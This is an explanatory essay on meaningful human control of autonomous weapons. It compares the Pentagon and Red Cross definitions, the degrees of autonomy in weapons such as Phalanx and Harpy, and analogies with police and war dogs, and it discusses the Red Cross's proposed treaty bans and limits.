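# Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons, from Chosen Targets to Open-Ended Search

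## What makes a weapon autonomous, and how autonomy varies

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Some are old and simple, such as landmines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim at that moment. Others carry cameras, radar receivers and software, and search an area for something that matches a stored description. Armed forces already use several kinds, mostly against incoming missiles, radars and warships, and are investing in types that could strike a wider range of targets in more environments.

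Governments have discussed since 2014 whether autonomous weapons need separate rules, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to answer for it. How much is enough depends on the weapon. Few people worry about a missile that steers itself to a tank its operator has chosen, but many worry about a drone that patrols a province for a month looking for tanks. Most weapons fall somewhere between these two, and ranking them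 by autonomy is harder than it looks.

### Selecting, engaging and the target profile

Nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon depends on two verbs, "select" and "engage". To engage a target is to apply force to it. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack: detecting an object, tracking it, ranking it against others, timing the shot and guiding the munition to it. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", and machines have done parts of it for decades. To select a target is to determine which object, or which particular group of objects, will be attacked.

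An autonomous weapon selects targets by matching sensor readings to a target profile, the sensor pattern that it treats as a target. Its sensors measure heat, light, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions, and it strikes when the readings fit the profile. A profile can be the radar signature of a type of warship or simply the weight of a foot on a mine's pressure plate, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. The person who switches the weapon on therefore chooses only a description of a target. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

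### The Pentagon's definition and the Red Cross's

The United States published its definition in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change makes little difference because the Pentagon defines an operator as a person.

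The Pentagon contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still track the target, time the shot and steer itself in. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a weapon against the six tanks by the bridge is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends a weapon after any tank of that model in the valley, that weapon is autonomous, even if it hits the same six tanks.

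The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same core wording. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" after activation, with sensors and a generalised target profile triggering the strike. Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target already defined, does not count. Both organisations define an autonomous weapon by whether it selects targets and give little weight to how sophisticated it is, though they differ on borderline cases.

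The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive on autonomy in weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and treats the harm they have done to civilians as a warning about other autonomous weapons.

Homing missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. The Pentagon calls them semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator selected. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile and on a probability. The ICRC classifies weapons by what triggers the strike and has no semi-autonomous category for doubtful cases. Under its definition, a missile fired towards a known ship and left to find it could arguably count as autonomous or not.

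The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Pentagon sorts weapons for internal approval. Most new autonomous weapons need sign-off from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences don't need it at either stage. The ICRC wants a treaty, and it can use a wide definition because it proposes to sort the forbidden weapons from the permitted ones afterwards.

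In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that no agreed definition was in use internationally. That has partly changed. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador and chair of the CCW's group of governmental experts, told the preparatory meeting of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that on 4 September 2026 the group had adopted by consensus a report containing a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's own session, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He also drew a distinction very like the Pentagon's, between a formation that the people planning the attack have identified themselves and a class of objects within which the system determines what to strike.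 A weapon that works from a class still falls within the description.

The chair's text of September 2025 covered weapons that can "select and engage" targets, and delegations argued at length about adding "identify", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, included all three verbs. Adding a verb can narrow the definition. If a weapon must do all three things unaided to qualify, a government might say that its own weapon falls outside the definition because a person identified the target.

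### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe a weapon's autonomy by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to striking it. A person is in the loop if the weapon needs someone's approval for each attack. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop attacks once the weapon is active, although someone still chose to launch it. The Pentagon calls weapons with a person on the loop "operator-supervised" and counts them as autonomous.

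Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful but coarse. They describe whether anyone can approve or veto an attack, but not what that person knows. Someone who approves forty strikes an hour from a list on a screen is in the loop but may have no real control over the strikes. Many weapons also have several modes, so the crew can go from being in the loop to being on the loop by turning a switch.

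### Three duties under the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its duties matter most to the dispute. An earlier edition of the ICRC's paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), explains them in detail.

- Distinction. Attackers may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects, and must spare fighters who are surrendering, wounded or sick. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank or a military radar passes by its nature. A hotel passes only while troops are using it.
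- Proportionality. Nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The attacker makes this comparison beforehand, on what is reasonably foreseeable.
- Precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off or pause an attack once they can see that the target is a civilian one or that the harm would be excessive.

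These duties fall on people and presuppose that someone knows what is about to be hit. This is a problem with autonomous weapons, because the user has to judge whether a strike would be lawful before knowing the specific target. The ICRC argues that every attack by such a weapon begins when a person activates it, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that any strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

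### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a small British campaigning group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government had been saying that humans would always control its weapons. In an April 2013 paper, Article 36 asked what this control amounted to and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group later argued that hardly anyone accepts a machine applying force with no human control, but that a person who presses the fire button because a computer prompts it, with no real awareness of what is happening, is not really in control either. "Meaningful" stands for whatever is needed beyond that button press. The phrase spread quickly once the CCW talks opened in 2014, probably in part because diplomats with quite different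 policies could each interpret it to fit their own. Article 36 later built a full proposal for bans and limits around it.

"Meaningful human control" has not become the official wording. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Geneva draft of December 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published a programme of side events for the expert group's September 2026 meeting that included one on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

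### Six things that vary

The discussion so far treats autonomy as something a weapon has or lacks. This works for deciding which weapons a rule covers but poorly for comparing them, because autonomy involves at least six quantities that vary separately.

The definitions classify a weapon as autonomous by who picks the target. A person may pick a single vehicle, a particular formation, or only a class of targets, in which case the machine chooses among its members.

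Weapons that select their own targets can differ in how specific their target profiles are. The ICRC compares a weapon that looks for the signature of one type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over, when civilians may be fleeing in similar trucks. The second weapon is much more dangerous to civilians, although no person picks the individual target in either case.

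A weapon's search time, in hours, and search area, in square kilometres, are separate measures, though they tend to increase together in weapons that fly. The number of attacks it may make depends partly on its build. A drone that explodes on its target attacks once, while a gun can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

A designer cannot control how many civilians are present, because that depends on where the weapon is used. The same weapon may encounter none over open sea and thousands over a town. Weapons also differ in whether someone can recall them, meaning stop them after activation. Recall requires a working radio link, an attentive operator, and enough time to act before the strike. Where the link may fail, a designer can have the weapon disable or destroy itself after a set time, which limits the damage but does not let anyone decide whether a particular attack goes ahead.

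A weapon has what might be called bounded autonomy when it selects its own targets within limits set in advance on the types of target, the time and area of operation, or the number of attacks. Under the December 2025 draft, states should restrict target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Current practice is already fairly bounded. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where the military keeps civilians out, many are fixed in place, and in almost all cases an operator supervises in real time.

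### Six weapons compared

Six cases show how these quantities come apart. The first four exist, the field swarm has a real counterpart, and the last is hypothetical.

The locked-on drone is a small attack drone with a camera. Its operator finds and marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link on the way. The drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and does not meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

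Radar-homing missiles, the best known of which is the American HARM, fly towards the emissions of an enemy radar. In the case considered here, the crew fires at a particular radar it knows about, and the flight lasts minutes.

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends a warship. In automatic mode, its own radar looks for fast objects closing on the ship, and the gun tracks them and fires without waiting for approval, because a missile may be seconds away. The crew can stop it. Phalanx is autonomous under both definitions, but the Pentagon does not require senior review for supervised guns that defend crewed ships against missiles.

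Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it or its operator finds something to strike. Harpy finds its own targets. Its crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy radars, and it circles there for hours. When it detects emissions of a type in its library, it dives on the source.

The field swarm is a group of drones whose commander has marked out a field and sent them to strike anything in it. A real swarm attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, was broadly similar.

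A roaming weapon searches a wide area for a long time, and no person has chosen the particular target. For example, it might stay over a whole region for weeks, look for many kinds of military vehicles, and be able to attack several times.

| | Who picks the target | Target profile | Search time and area | Attacks | Civilians present | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-on drone | Operator | The one marked vehicle | Seconds; no search | One | Anyone near the vehicle | Until the link drops |
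| Radar-homing missile | Crew | A radar's emissions | Minutes; what the seeker can see | One | Anyone near the radar | None |
| Phalanx | The gun | Fast object closing on the ship | As long as it is switched on; a few kilometres | Many | Usually few at sea | At any time, if the crew is quick |
| Harpy | The munition | Emissions of listed radar types | Hours; a wide area | One | Varies with where radars stand | None in the original version |
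| Field swarm | The drones | Anything in the field | Minutes; one field | One per drone | None, if the commander is right about the field | Depends on the link |
| Roaming weapon | The weapon | Many kinds of military vehicle | Weeks; a region | Several | Unknown at launch, and changing | Depends on the link |

Four of these weapons can be ordered from most to least constrained, if all of them operate over the same ground and the roaming weapon has no radio link: the locked-on drone, the radar-homing missile, Harpy, and the roaming weapon. Each step relaxes at least one constraint and tightens none. The missile and Harpy, for example, both home on radar emissions, strike once, and cannot be recalled. They differ only in that a crew picked the missile's radar and the missile has only minutes in which to find the wrong one, while Harpy spends hours looking for a radar that nobody may have known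 was there. This ordering is presumably why people talk so easily about a spectrum of autonomy.

Phalanx and the field swarm do not fit this pattern. Phalanx picks its own targets, as Harpy and the roaming weapon do, yet it is the easiest of the six to call off because its crew can cease fire. The crew that fires the radar-homing missile cannot stop it after launch, although the Pentagon counts the missile as less autonomous than Phalanx. Phalanx may also stay on watch far longer than Harpy can fly, but it searches only within a few kilometres of its own ship.

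The field swarm is much more tightly bounded in time and area than Harpy, but its target profile is the loosest of all. Harpy will ignore a farmer, an ambulance or a wounded soldier because none of them emits like an air-defence radar, whereas the swarm will not ignore any that are in the field. The commander's safeguard is the boundary, which works only if the commander is right about what is inside it for as long as the drones are there. Even the roaming weapon has a narrower target profile, and with a reliable satellite link it would also be better than Harpy on recall.

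The six quantities don't determine whether Harpy or the field swarm is more autonomous. Ranking them requires deciding, for example, how many extra hours of searching count as much as a given looseness in the target profile, and neither the definitions nor the engineering provides a way to do that. People who disagree about these weapons often weigh the quantities differently. The Pentagon's definition is based only on who picks the target. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, so it would be much more likely to object to the field swarm than to Harpy. Someone who worries mainly about what can change between launch and strike would question the roaming weapon first, and would probably have more questions about Harpy than about the field swarm.

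## The police dog and the roaming dog

The two ends of this range are easier to picture with dogs. Suppose a police handler sees a man jump out of a stolen car and run, and sends a dog after him. The dog works out how to reach him and bring him down, but the handler chose the target. Now suppose someone trains a dog to attack criminals, lets it loose in a city and goes home. This dog decides for itself whom to attack. Most people accept the police dog, at least in principle, but hardly anyone would accept the roaming dog, even if it were better trained.

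The police dog's handler picks its target, sends it out for a minute or so over a few hundred metres, and can call it off. The roaming dog picks its own target and has days to search a city, with nobody near enough to stop it. A man wrongly bitten by the police dog can easily find out which officer released it, whereas a victim of the roaming dog must first find out whose dog it is. Weapons also differ in who chooses the target, how long and how widely they search, and whether someone can recall them. Responsibility for a bite is a separate matter, because it depends more on law and record-keeping than on the dog.

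Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has likened homing missiles to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect" (Lipton, 2023, *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*). Like the dog, a homing missile chases a target that someone else has chosen, but the crew that fired it generally cannot call it off.

Human Rights Watch's *Bringing Dystopian Dogs to Heel* (2025) refers to the Mechanical Hound of Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, an eight-legged machine that hunts dissidents and goes off on its own once its keepers release it. The Hound is much like the roaming dog, except that in the novel its keepers set it to one person's scent.

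Two real weapons, the radar-homing HARM and the loitering Harpy, differ in much the same way as the two dogs. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) says HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres of ground. Harpy is still much more limited than the roaming dog, because it attacks only radars.

### Who answers for a bite

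Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a strike that the weapon chose by itself, a problem they call the responsibility gap. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, thinks comparing these weapons to military dogs offers a solution. He makes the comparison in a 2021 chapter, *The Robot Dogs of War*, and again in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, where he rejects comparisons with the Terminator.

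A dog acts on its own, sometimes unpredictably, and cannot be guilty of a crime. When a dog mauls someone, people still hold the owner or handler responsible, and they may ask whether the trainer or even the breeder is also to blame. If the authorities kill the dog, they do so to protect the public, not as punishment. Baker argues that an autonomous weapon likewise acts independently and cannot be guilty, but that a person can still answer for what it does.

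British defence researchers have turned this argument into an ethics card for project teams, Principles into Practice's *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*. The card adds an example in which a new neighbour asks you to look after their dog, Fido, and leaves a note about his meals and favourite toy. If Fido bites the postman, you are accountable because you were in charge of him, but your neighbour shares the blame if the note left out that Fido hates postmen. The neighbour stands for whoever built or trained the weapon, and the card is meant to make project teams consider whether a manual is enough or whether operators need thorough hands-on training.

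Baker has a good reply to the claim that independence makes blame impossible, but it does not help anyone decide which weapons to release, because it applies equally to both dogs. The owner of the roaming dog would also be responsible for its bites, and a court would probably find the case easy. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, cite the old legal principle of scienter, under which the owner or handler of an animal known to be dangerous is responsible for the injuries it causes. This responsibility does not entitle the owner to let the dog out, even if the owner promises to compensate every victim in full.

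There is also some doubt about whether anyone would be held accountable for a dog's actions in war. According to the card, accountability is never an issue, whether the animal is a neighbour's pet, a police dog or a dog serving with special forces. The legal scholar Crootof (2018) disagrees in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*. Crootof considers animals in many ways the best available comparison for autonomous weapons, because they act independently, cannot learn the law of war and cannot form criminal intent. But there is no international law of animal combatants, and the Geneva Conventions presume that combatants are human. The only mention of animals in armed conflict in any treaty on the law of war is a ban, in a protocol to the CCW, on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses.

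Crootof imagines a war dog that mistakenly carries explosives under a school bus, and finds it unclear whether anyone would be responsible, though at least one other scholar has suggested that the handler would be. Part of the difficulty is that responsibility can be civil or criminal. A dog's owner usually pays damages for a bite, and a court can order this without finding that the owner meant any harm. But a war crime requires a wilful act, so a commander would not be guilty of one for a strike they did not foresee.

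Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for the harm their autonomous weapons do, meaning liable without proof of fault. This is similar to how scienter treats the keeper of a dangerous animal. Governments could add the rule for dogs to the law of war, which does not yet include it. Baker's argument is sound as a view of who ought to answer for a weapon, but the card overstates the certainty about who would.

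### A dog in a dark building

Ordinary police work produces cases between the police dog and the roaming dog. Suppose an alarm goes off in a warehouse at night. An officer believes a burglar is inside, has seen nobody, and sends in a dog. The officer has chosen a building and assumed that whoever is in it is the burglar, leaving the dog to choose the person.

How much the dog decides after that depends on its training. Some police forces teach their dogs to "find and bite". The dog bites the person it finds and holds on until the handler orders it to let go. Others teach "bark and hold", in which the dog stops short, barks until the handler arrives, and bites only if the person runs or attacks.

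When a bark-and-hold dog finds someone sitting still, its handler decides whether it bites. The handler is then in the loop, like the operator of a loitering munition who must approve a strike by radio. If the person panics and runs, the dog decides instead. A handler waiting outside cannot prevent a find-and-bite dog from biting, only cut the bite short.

Neither dog can tell a burglar from a night cleaner, a homeless man asleep behind the boxes or a second officer who came in through the back. Handlers commonly shout a warning before releasing the dog, which gives innocent people a chance to come out but doesn't help anyone who is asleep or deaf. Bark and hold gives a bystander who keeps still a fair chance of escaping unhurt, whereas find and bite relies much more on the handler being right about who is inside. The commander who sends a swarm to strike anything in a marked field relies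 on the same kind of judgement.

The warehouse dog picks its own target, as the roaming dog does, but it searches only one building, for only a few minutes, with its handler at the door.

Special forces use dogs in a more violent version of this search. Baker describes "combat assault dogs", which go into buildings ahead of the soldiers, usually with a camera strapped on, and whose training is to attack anyone they find who is armed. "Armed" works as a target profile here, and a narrower one than "anyone inside". The dog does not usually do the killing itself. Baker does repeat one unconfirmed newspaper report of an ambush of a British patrol in northern Syria in 2018, in which the handler took off the dog's muzzle and sent it into a building from which the patrol was under fire. The shooting stopped. When the soldiers went in, they found the dog standing over a gunman with his throat torn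 out. The handler had good reason to think that there were enemies in the building, but on this account the patrol learned whom the dog had attacked only afterwards. (A drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly worked in a similar way, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*: its operators directed it to the station, and its software picked the specific target.)

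Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, claims in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* that war dogs already meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. He is right about the dog in the building, but a dog that a handler sends after a running man is semi-autonomous, because the handler selected the man. The same dog could be used both ways on the same night, so its classification under the Pentagon's test depends on how it is used, much as the classification of some homing missiles depends on how their crews fire them.

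Hipple also argues more broadly that because people have taken dogs to war for 2,600 years and now trust them to guard their children, "History has taught us not to be afraid." But people learned to live with dogs partly by relying on fences, leads and muzzles, and the patrol's dog in Syria wore a muzzle until its handler decided to take it off. Dogs' long record is good evidence that people can manage a dangerous and independent creature under restraint, but little evidence about one that roams unrestrained.

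### Walls, leashes and dolphins

The British card describes two ways to restrain a dog. An owner can let it run free inside a walled exercise area or take it anywhere on a short leash. The owner can lengthen the leash when that seems safe and shorten it again if things change.

For a weapon, the wall is a geographical limit and the leash is a radio link to an operator. The geographical limit works even when nobody is paying attention, but it doesn't protect a child who is already inside the area. With a radio link, the operator can react to the child, but jamming can cut the link.

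A controlled animal can become a roaming one in the middle of a fight if it loses its handler. Feldman and colleagues recount a battle in 331 BC in which Alexander's army hemmed in the war elephants of the Persian king Darius until they lost their mahouts, or riders. The elephants then lashed out and did more damage to their own side than they had done to Alexander's. Feldman and colleagues expect that a drone swarm that loses its communications could also become erratic, and they want it to disengage before that happens.

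Heather Roff, a researcher on military ethics, argues in Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016) that humans can have meaningful control over an animal without a handler close by. Her example is the US Navy's dolphins and sea lions, which hunt for mines, recover lost objects and occasionally intercept divers. Unlike a dog with its handler, they work in open water, out of their trainers' sight, and adapt to what they find without new instructions. In her view, the animal and the trainer form a team, in which the trainer is responsible for training, certification and the choice of assignment.

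Roff supports this with *Florida v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court accepted a police drug dog's certification and continued training as adequate evidence that its nose was reliable. Roff argues that a weapon that learns would need the same regular practice with its handler, and could not sit in a warehouse until a war began. She also thinks the comparison bears on how states should limit such weapons in time, distance and space.

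The dolphins show that someone can responsibly send an animal out of sight, but their task is easy. They carry no weapons, and an error in a mine hunt usually means a missed mine or a wasted trip, not an attack on the wrong person. Roff herself says the hardest point is the gap between a commander's decision to deploy a weapon and the weapon's later determination of what to hit, and that gap matters much less for a dolphin looking for mines.

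### Copying, scale, lethality and perception

Dogs differ from weapons in ways that weaken the comparison, though some of the differences favour the weapon. Hipple points out that training a dog is slow and imperfect and produces a different result in each animal, whereas a manufacturer that has built one good autonomous weapon can copy it on an industrial scale. He counts this in the weapon's favour, but it is also the main reason to worry, because a fault in a weapon's software is present in every copy, while a dog's bad habit is limited to that dog. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the most recent defence of the comparison with dogs, concedes that networked weapons can spread one system's mistake across many others, and that a machine's error is more likely than a dog's to be a symptom of a wider failing. However, engineers can run the same software through thousands of trials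 and send a correction to every copy, and dog trainers can do neither.

The relationship between handler and animal is also harder to reproduce with many machines. Wood thinks a good handler gets a feel for when a dog is about to misbehave, and wants soldiers to acquire the same feel for an autonomous system by taking part in its training and trying hard to trick it. This is plausible for a soldier with one machine, but less so for one who opens a crate of forty new drones. Wood suggests pairing the soldier with a particular AI program that can run on whichever drone is available, so that the partnership continues if a drone is lost. That would help as long as the program stays the same, but a software update could suddenly change its behaviour.

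The difference in lethality may matter most. A bite takes time, and a handler who sees that the dog has the wrong man can call it off and get him to a hospital. An operator can't call off a drone once it has exploded on its target. People surely tolerate police dogs partly because their victims nearly always survive, and it would be a mistake to extend that tolerance to weapons that kill at once.

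Dogs and autonomous weapons seem to perceive the world differently, since a dog lives among people and a weapon matches sensor readings to a profile, but both can suffer from something like bad training data. Wood lists bad training data among the reasons machines go wrong, along with programming errors and enemy jamming, and says that dogs go wrong out of fear or frenzy. But in the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks by practising on Soviet ones. Soviet tanks ran on diesel and German ones on petrol, and Crootof relates that in battle the dogs sought out the tanks that smelled familiar. The trainers had unintentionally taught the dogs to find Soviet tanks rather than tanks in general, a problem that people who train image-recognition software also run into.

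Crootof also objects that the comparison makes weapons seem more independent than they are. Unlike a dog, a weapon runs on software that an engineer can rewrite, and an operator can switch some weapons to a mode in which a person approves each target. This makes a roaming weapon harder to excuse than a roaming dog, which wanders by nature. The weapon searches a whole region for weeks only because somebody built it to do so and then chose to let it.

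### What the handler has to know

Wood's main conclusion holds despite most of these differences. Whoever decides to "take off the leash" is responsible for judging whether doing so is lawful and right, and must hold the weapon back if it is not. The weapon's independence does not excuse the handler, because they knew about it beforehand. This conclusion is about what people owe each other, so it does not depend on a law of animal combatants, and it applies at least as strongly to a machine that explodes as to a dog.

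Wood's standard also counts against the roaming weapon, which Wood does not discuss. Wood asks handlers to be familiar with their systems and warns that even a familiar one may behave unexpectedly in a new environment. The officer at the warehouse door knows the dog and can see the building. Whoever releases a roaming weapon may know it just as well, but cannot know all the places and people it will come across over several weeks. Each extra day and kilometre is likely to add more. By Wood's standard, then, nobody knows enough to judge that release, even if a named officer has agreed to answer for the result. A smaller area or a shorter search would make the judgement easier. So would a weapon that stops when it finds something and waits for a person to decide, as a bark-and-hold dog is supposed to do.

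## The case for banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest

Wood's standard works only if each handler chooses to follow it. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that would make restraint compulsory without banning every autonomous weapon. Cordula Droege, an ICRC official, said in November 2026 that the treaty should set red lines, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026).

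The ICRC proposed the basic scheme in 2021. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. They would limit the types of target for the rest, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the settings they are used in, and would require a means for a person to intervene. The British group Article 36 welcomed this structure in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, as did the coalition Stop Killer Robots in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. Shortly before the CCW conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked governments to negotiate a binding protocol on these lines within a year. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*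 (2026), Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding result, and governments instead agreed to two years of talks that may not produce one.

The law of armed conflict already rules out some autonomous weapons, so supporters of a treaty have to explain why that isn't enough. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that existing rules leave some questions unanswered and that states disagree about which limits follow from them. For example, two governments can both promise to distinguish soldiers from civilians but disagree about whether a week-long unsupervised search is compatible with that promise. The ICRC also thinks bans work best when states adopt them early. States banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. With anti-personnel mines, they tried restrictions first and agreed to a ban only after the mines had harmed many civilians.

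### Weapons that nobody can predict

The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that some autonomous weapons fail this test because their users cannot predict what will trigger them, and it compares using them to firing blind. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation. Such a weapon may behave differently by the time it strikes than it did when engineers tested it.

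The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) objects that unpredictability is a matter of degree. He would consider allowing a weapon that learns if it does not learn during missions, carries a small warhead and flies only a short distance over trenches that civilians left long ago. His position is closer to the ICRC's than it seems, because a weapon that stops learning before its mission avoids the ICRC's main objection.

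Swarms are a harder case because drones that react to one another can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of them. The ICRC says that a commander could predict a complex swarm's behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and concludes that such swarms would probably be unlawful in any setting if they rely on machine learning. This conclusion seems too strong, because artillery crews also work with probabilities. Their shells scatter, but they can fire lawfully if they know how far the shells scatter and who is within reach. For a swarm, too, it matters how widely its behaviour varies and whether anyone has measured that variation under realistic conditions.

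Even a weapon that never learns can behave unexpectedly in an unfamiliar place. The ICRC therefore expects users to understand what the target profile contains and how darkness, bad weather and enemy decoys affect the sensors. A user who cannot learn this for a particular mission should not switch the weapon on, even if using it elsewhere would be lawful.

### Weapons that target people

There is a legal and a moral argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds, while the weapon's target profile stays the same. A soldier may surrender, faint or be wounded after the user activates the weapon, and from that moment nobody may legally attack them.

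Software would have trouble recognising many of these changes. The ICRC points out that a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so may depend on their motives. Someone who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while someone who steals them for the enemy does not, though both thefts would look the same on camera.

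The ICRC adds that large-scale use of such weapons could leave no survivors, because a swarm unable to recognise surrender might keep striking people who had surrendered or been wounded. The law forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Artillery crews also kill soldiers they cannot see, including some who have just raised their hands, and this does not make artillery illegal. But a gunner fires at a place where there is reason to think enemy soldiers are fighting now, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon leaves it to find people later. The legal argument is therefore much stronger against a weapon that hunts soldiers for hours than against one that strikes a trench within seconds, although the ICRC would ban both. It says armed forces currently use autonomous weapons against objects, so they would give up little by agreeing to the ban. The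 swarm attack near Bakhmut suggests this is becoming less true.

The proposed ban covers only weapons that look for people. A weapon that looks for tanks could remain legal even though it would kill the crews. The ICRC justifies this difference legally by arguing that a tank is a military objective by nature and usually remains one. The heads of the United Nations and the ICRC appealed to a moral argument in August 2026 when they called the machine targeting of humans a "moral red line" (Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026)). It is harder to justify allowing weapons that kill tank crews on those moral grounds.

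### Limits on the rest

The ICRC thinks a commander can judge every possible strike in advance only if there are few possible outcomes. Each limit it proposes either reduces the number of outcomes or makes them easier to judge.

The limit on targets would confine weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects, such as a civilian van that the army has borrowed to carry soldiers, are lawful targets only for a time. A bridge can become a lawful target because enemy forces are about to cross it, but no sensor can measure their intentions. The law also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is still being used that way. A weapon that identifies vans by shape cannot apply this rule, because it cannot judge whether a van's use is in doubt.

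The limit on duration matters because circumstances can change between activation and strike. Civilians may move closer to a target, and the value of destroying it may fall. An air-defence radar might matter a lot on the morning of an air raid and hardly at all a week later, after the front has moved. The commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against the target's value before launching the weapon, and the longer the weapon searches, the more that judgement depends on guesswork.

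A larger area contains more objects that could set the weapon off by mistake. Suppose a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in a district where some civilian vehicles could also trigger it. The ICRC would call that an indiscriminate attack, and would say the same if the commander did not know what else in the district could trigger a strike. If the area is small enough to survey, the commander can find this out before activating the weapon.

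Scale matters because errors repeat. A weapon with twenty munitions and a faulty profile can make the same mistake twenty times before anyone notices.

The limit on setting would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and civilian objects altogether. This strictest of the limits is necessary because even a good target profile describes only the target, not the people and objects near it. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gives the example of a loitering munition that dives on an enemy radar on infrastructure that civilians also use (HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The munition may identify the radar correctly and still cause unlawful harm.

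Finally, the ICRC wants someone to supervise the weapon, with the means to intervene and deactivate it in time. A supervisor can respond to changes that the commander did not foresee. Where necessary, the weapon should destroy or disable itself, which at least prevents it from becoming like a landmine after its mission.

These rules would affect the six weapons compared earlier differently. The locked-on drone falls outside them because its operator has chosen the vehicle, and the radar-homing missile arguably does too, because its crew fires it at a particular radar. Phalanx would probably be allowed when it defends a ship on the high seas against incoming missiles, a use that Gisel considers relatively low-risk. Harpy has an acceptable kind of target, but its original version cannot be recalled and its crew may not know what is next to the radars. The field swarm would be illegal if "anything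 in the field" includes people. The roaming weapon would break the limits on duration, area and setting, however good its software is. The ICRC does not say how many hours or square kilometres are too many, so Harpy's long search is much harder to assess than the roaming weapon's.

### How much fits into one attack

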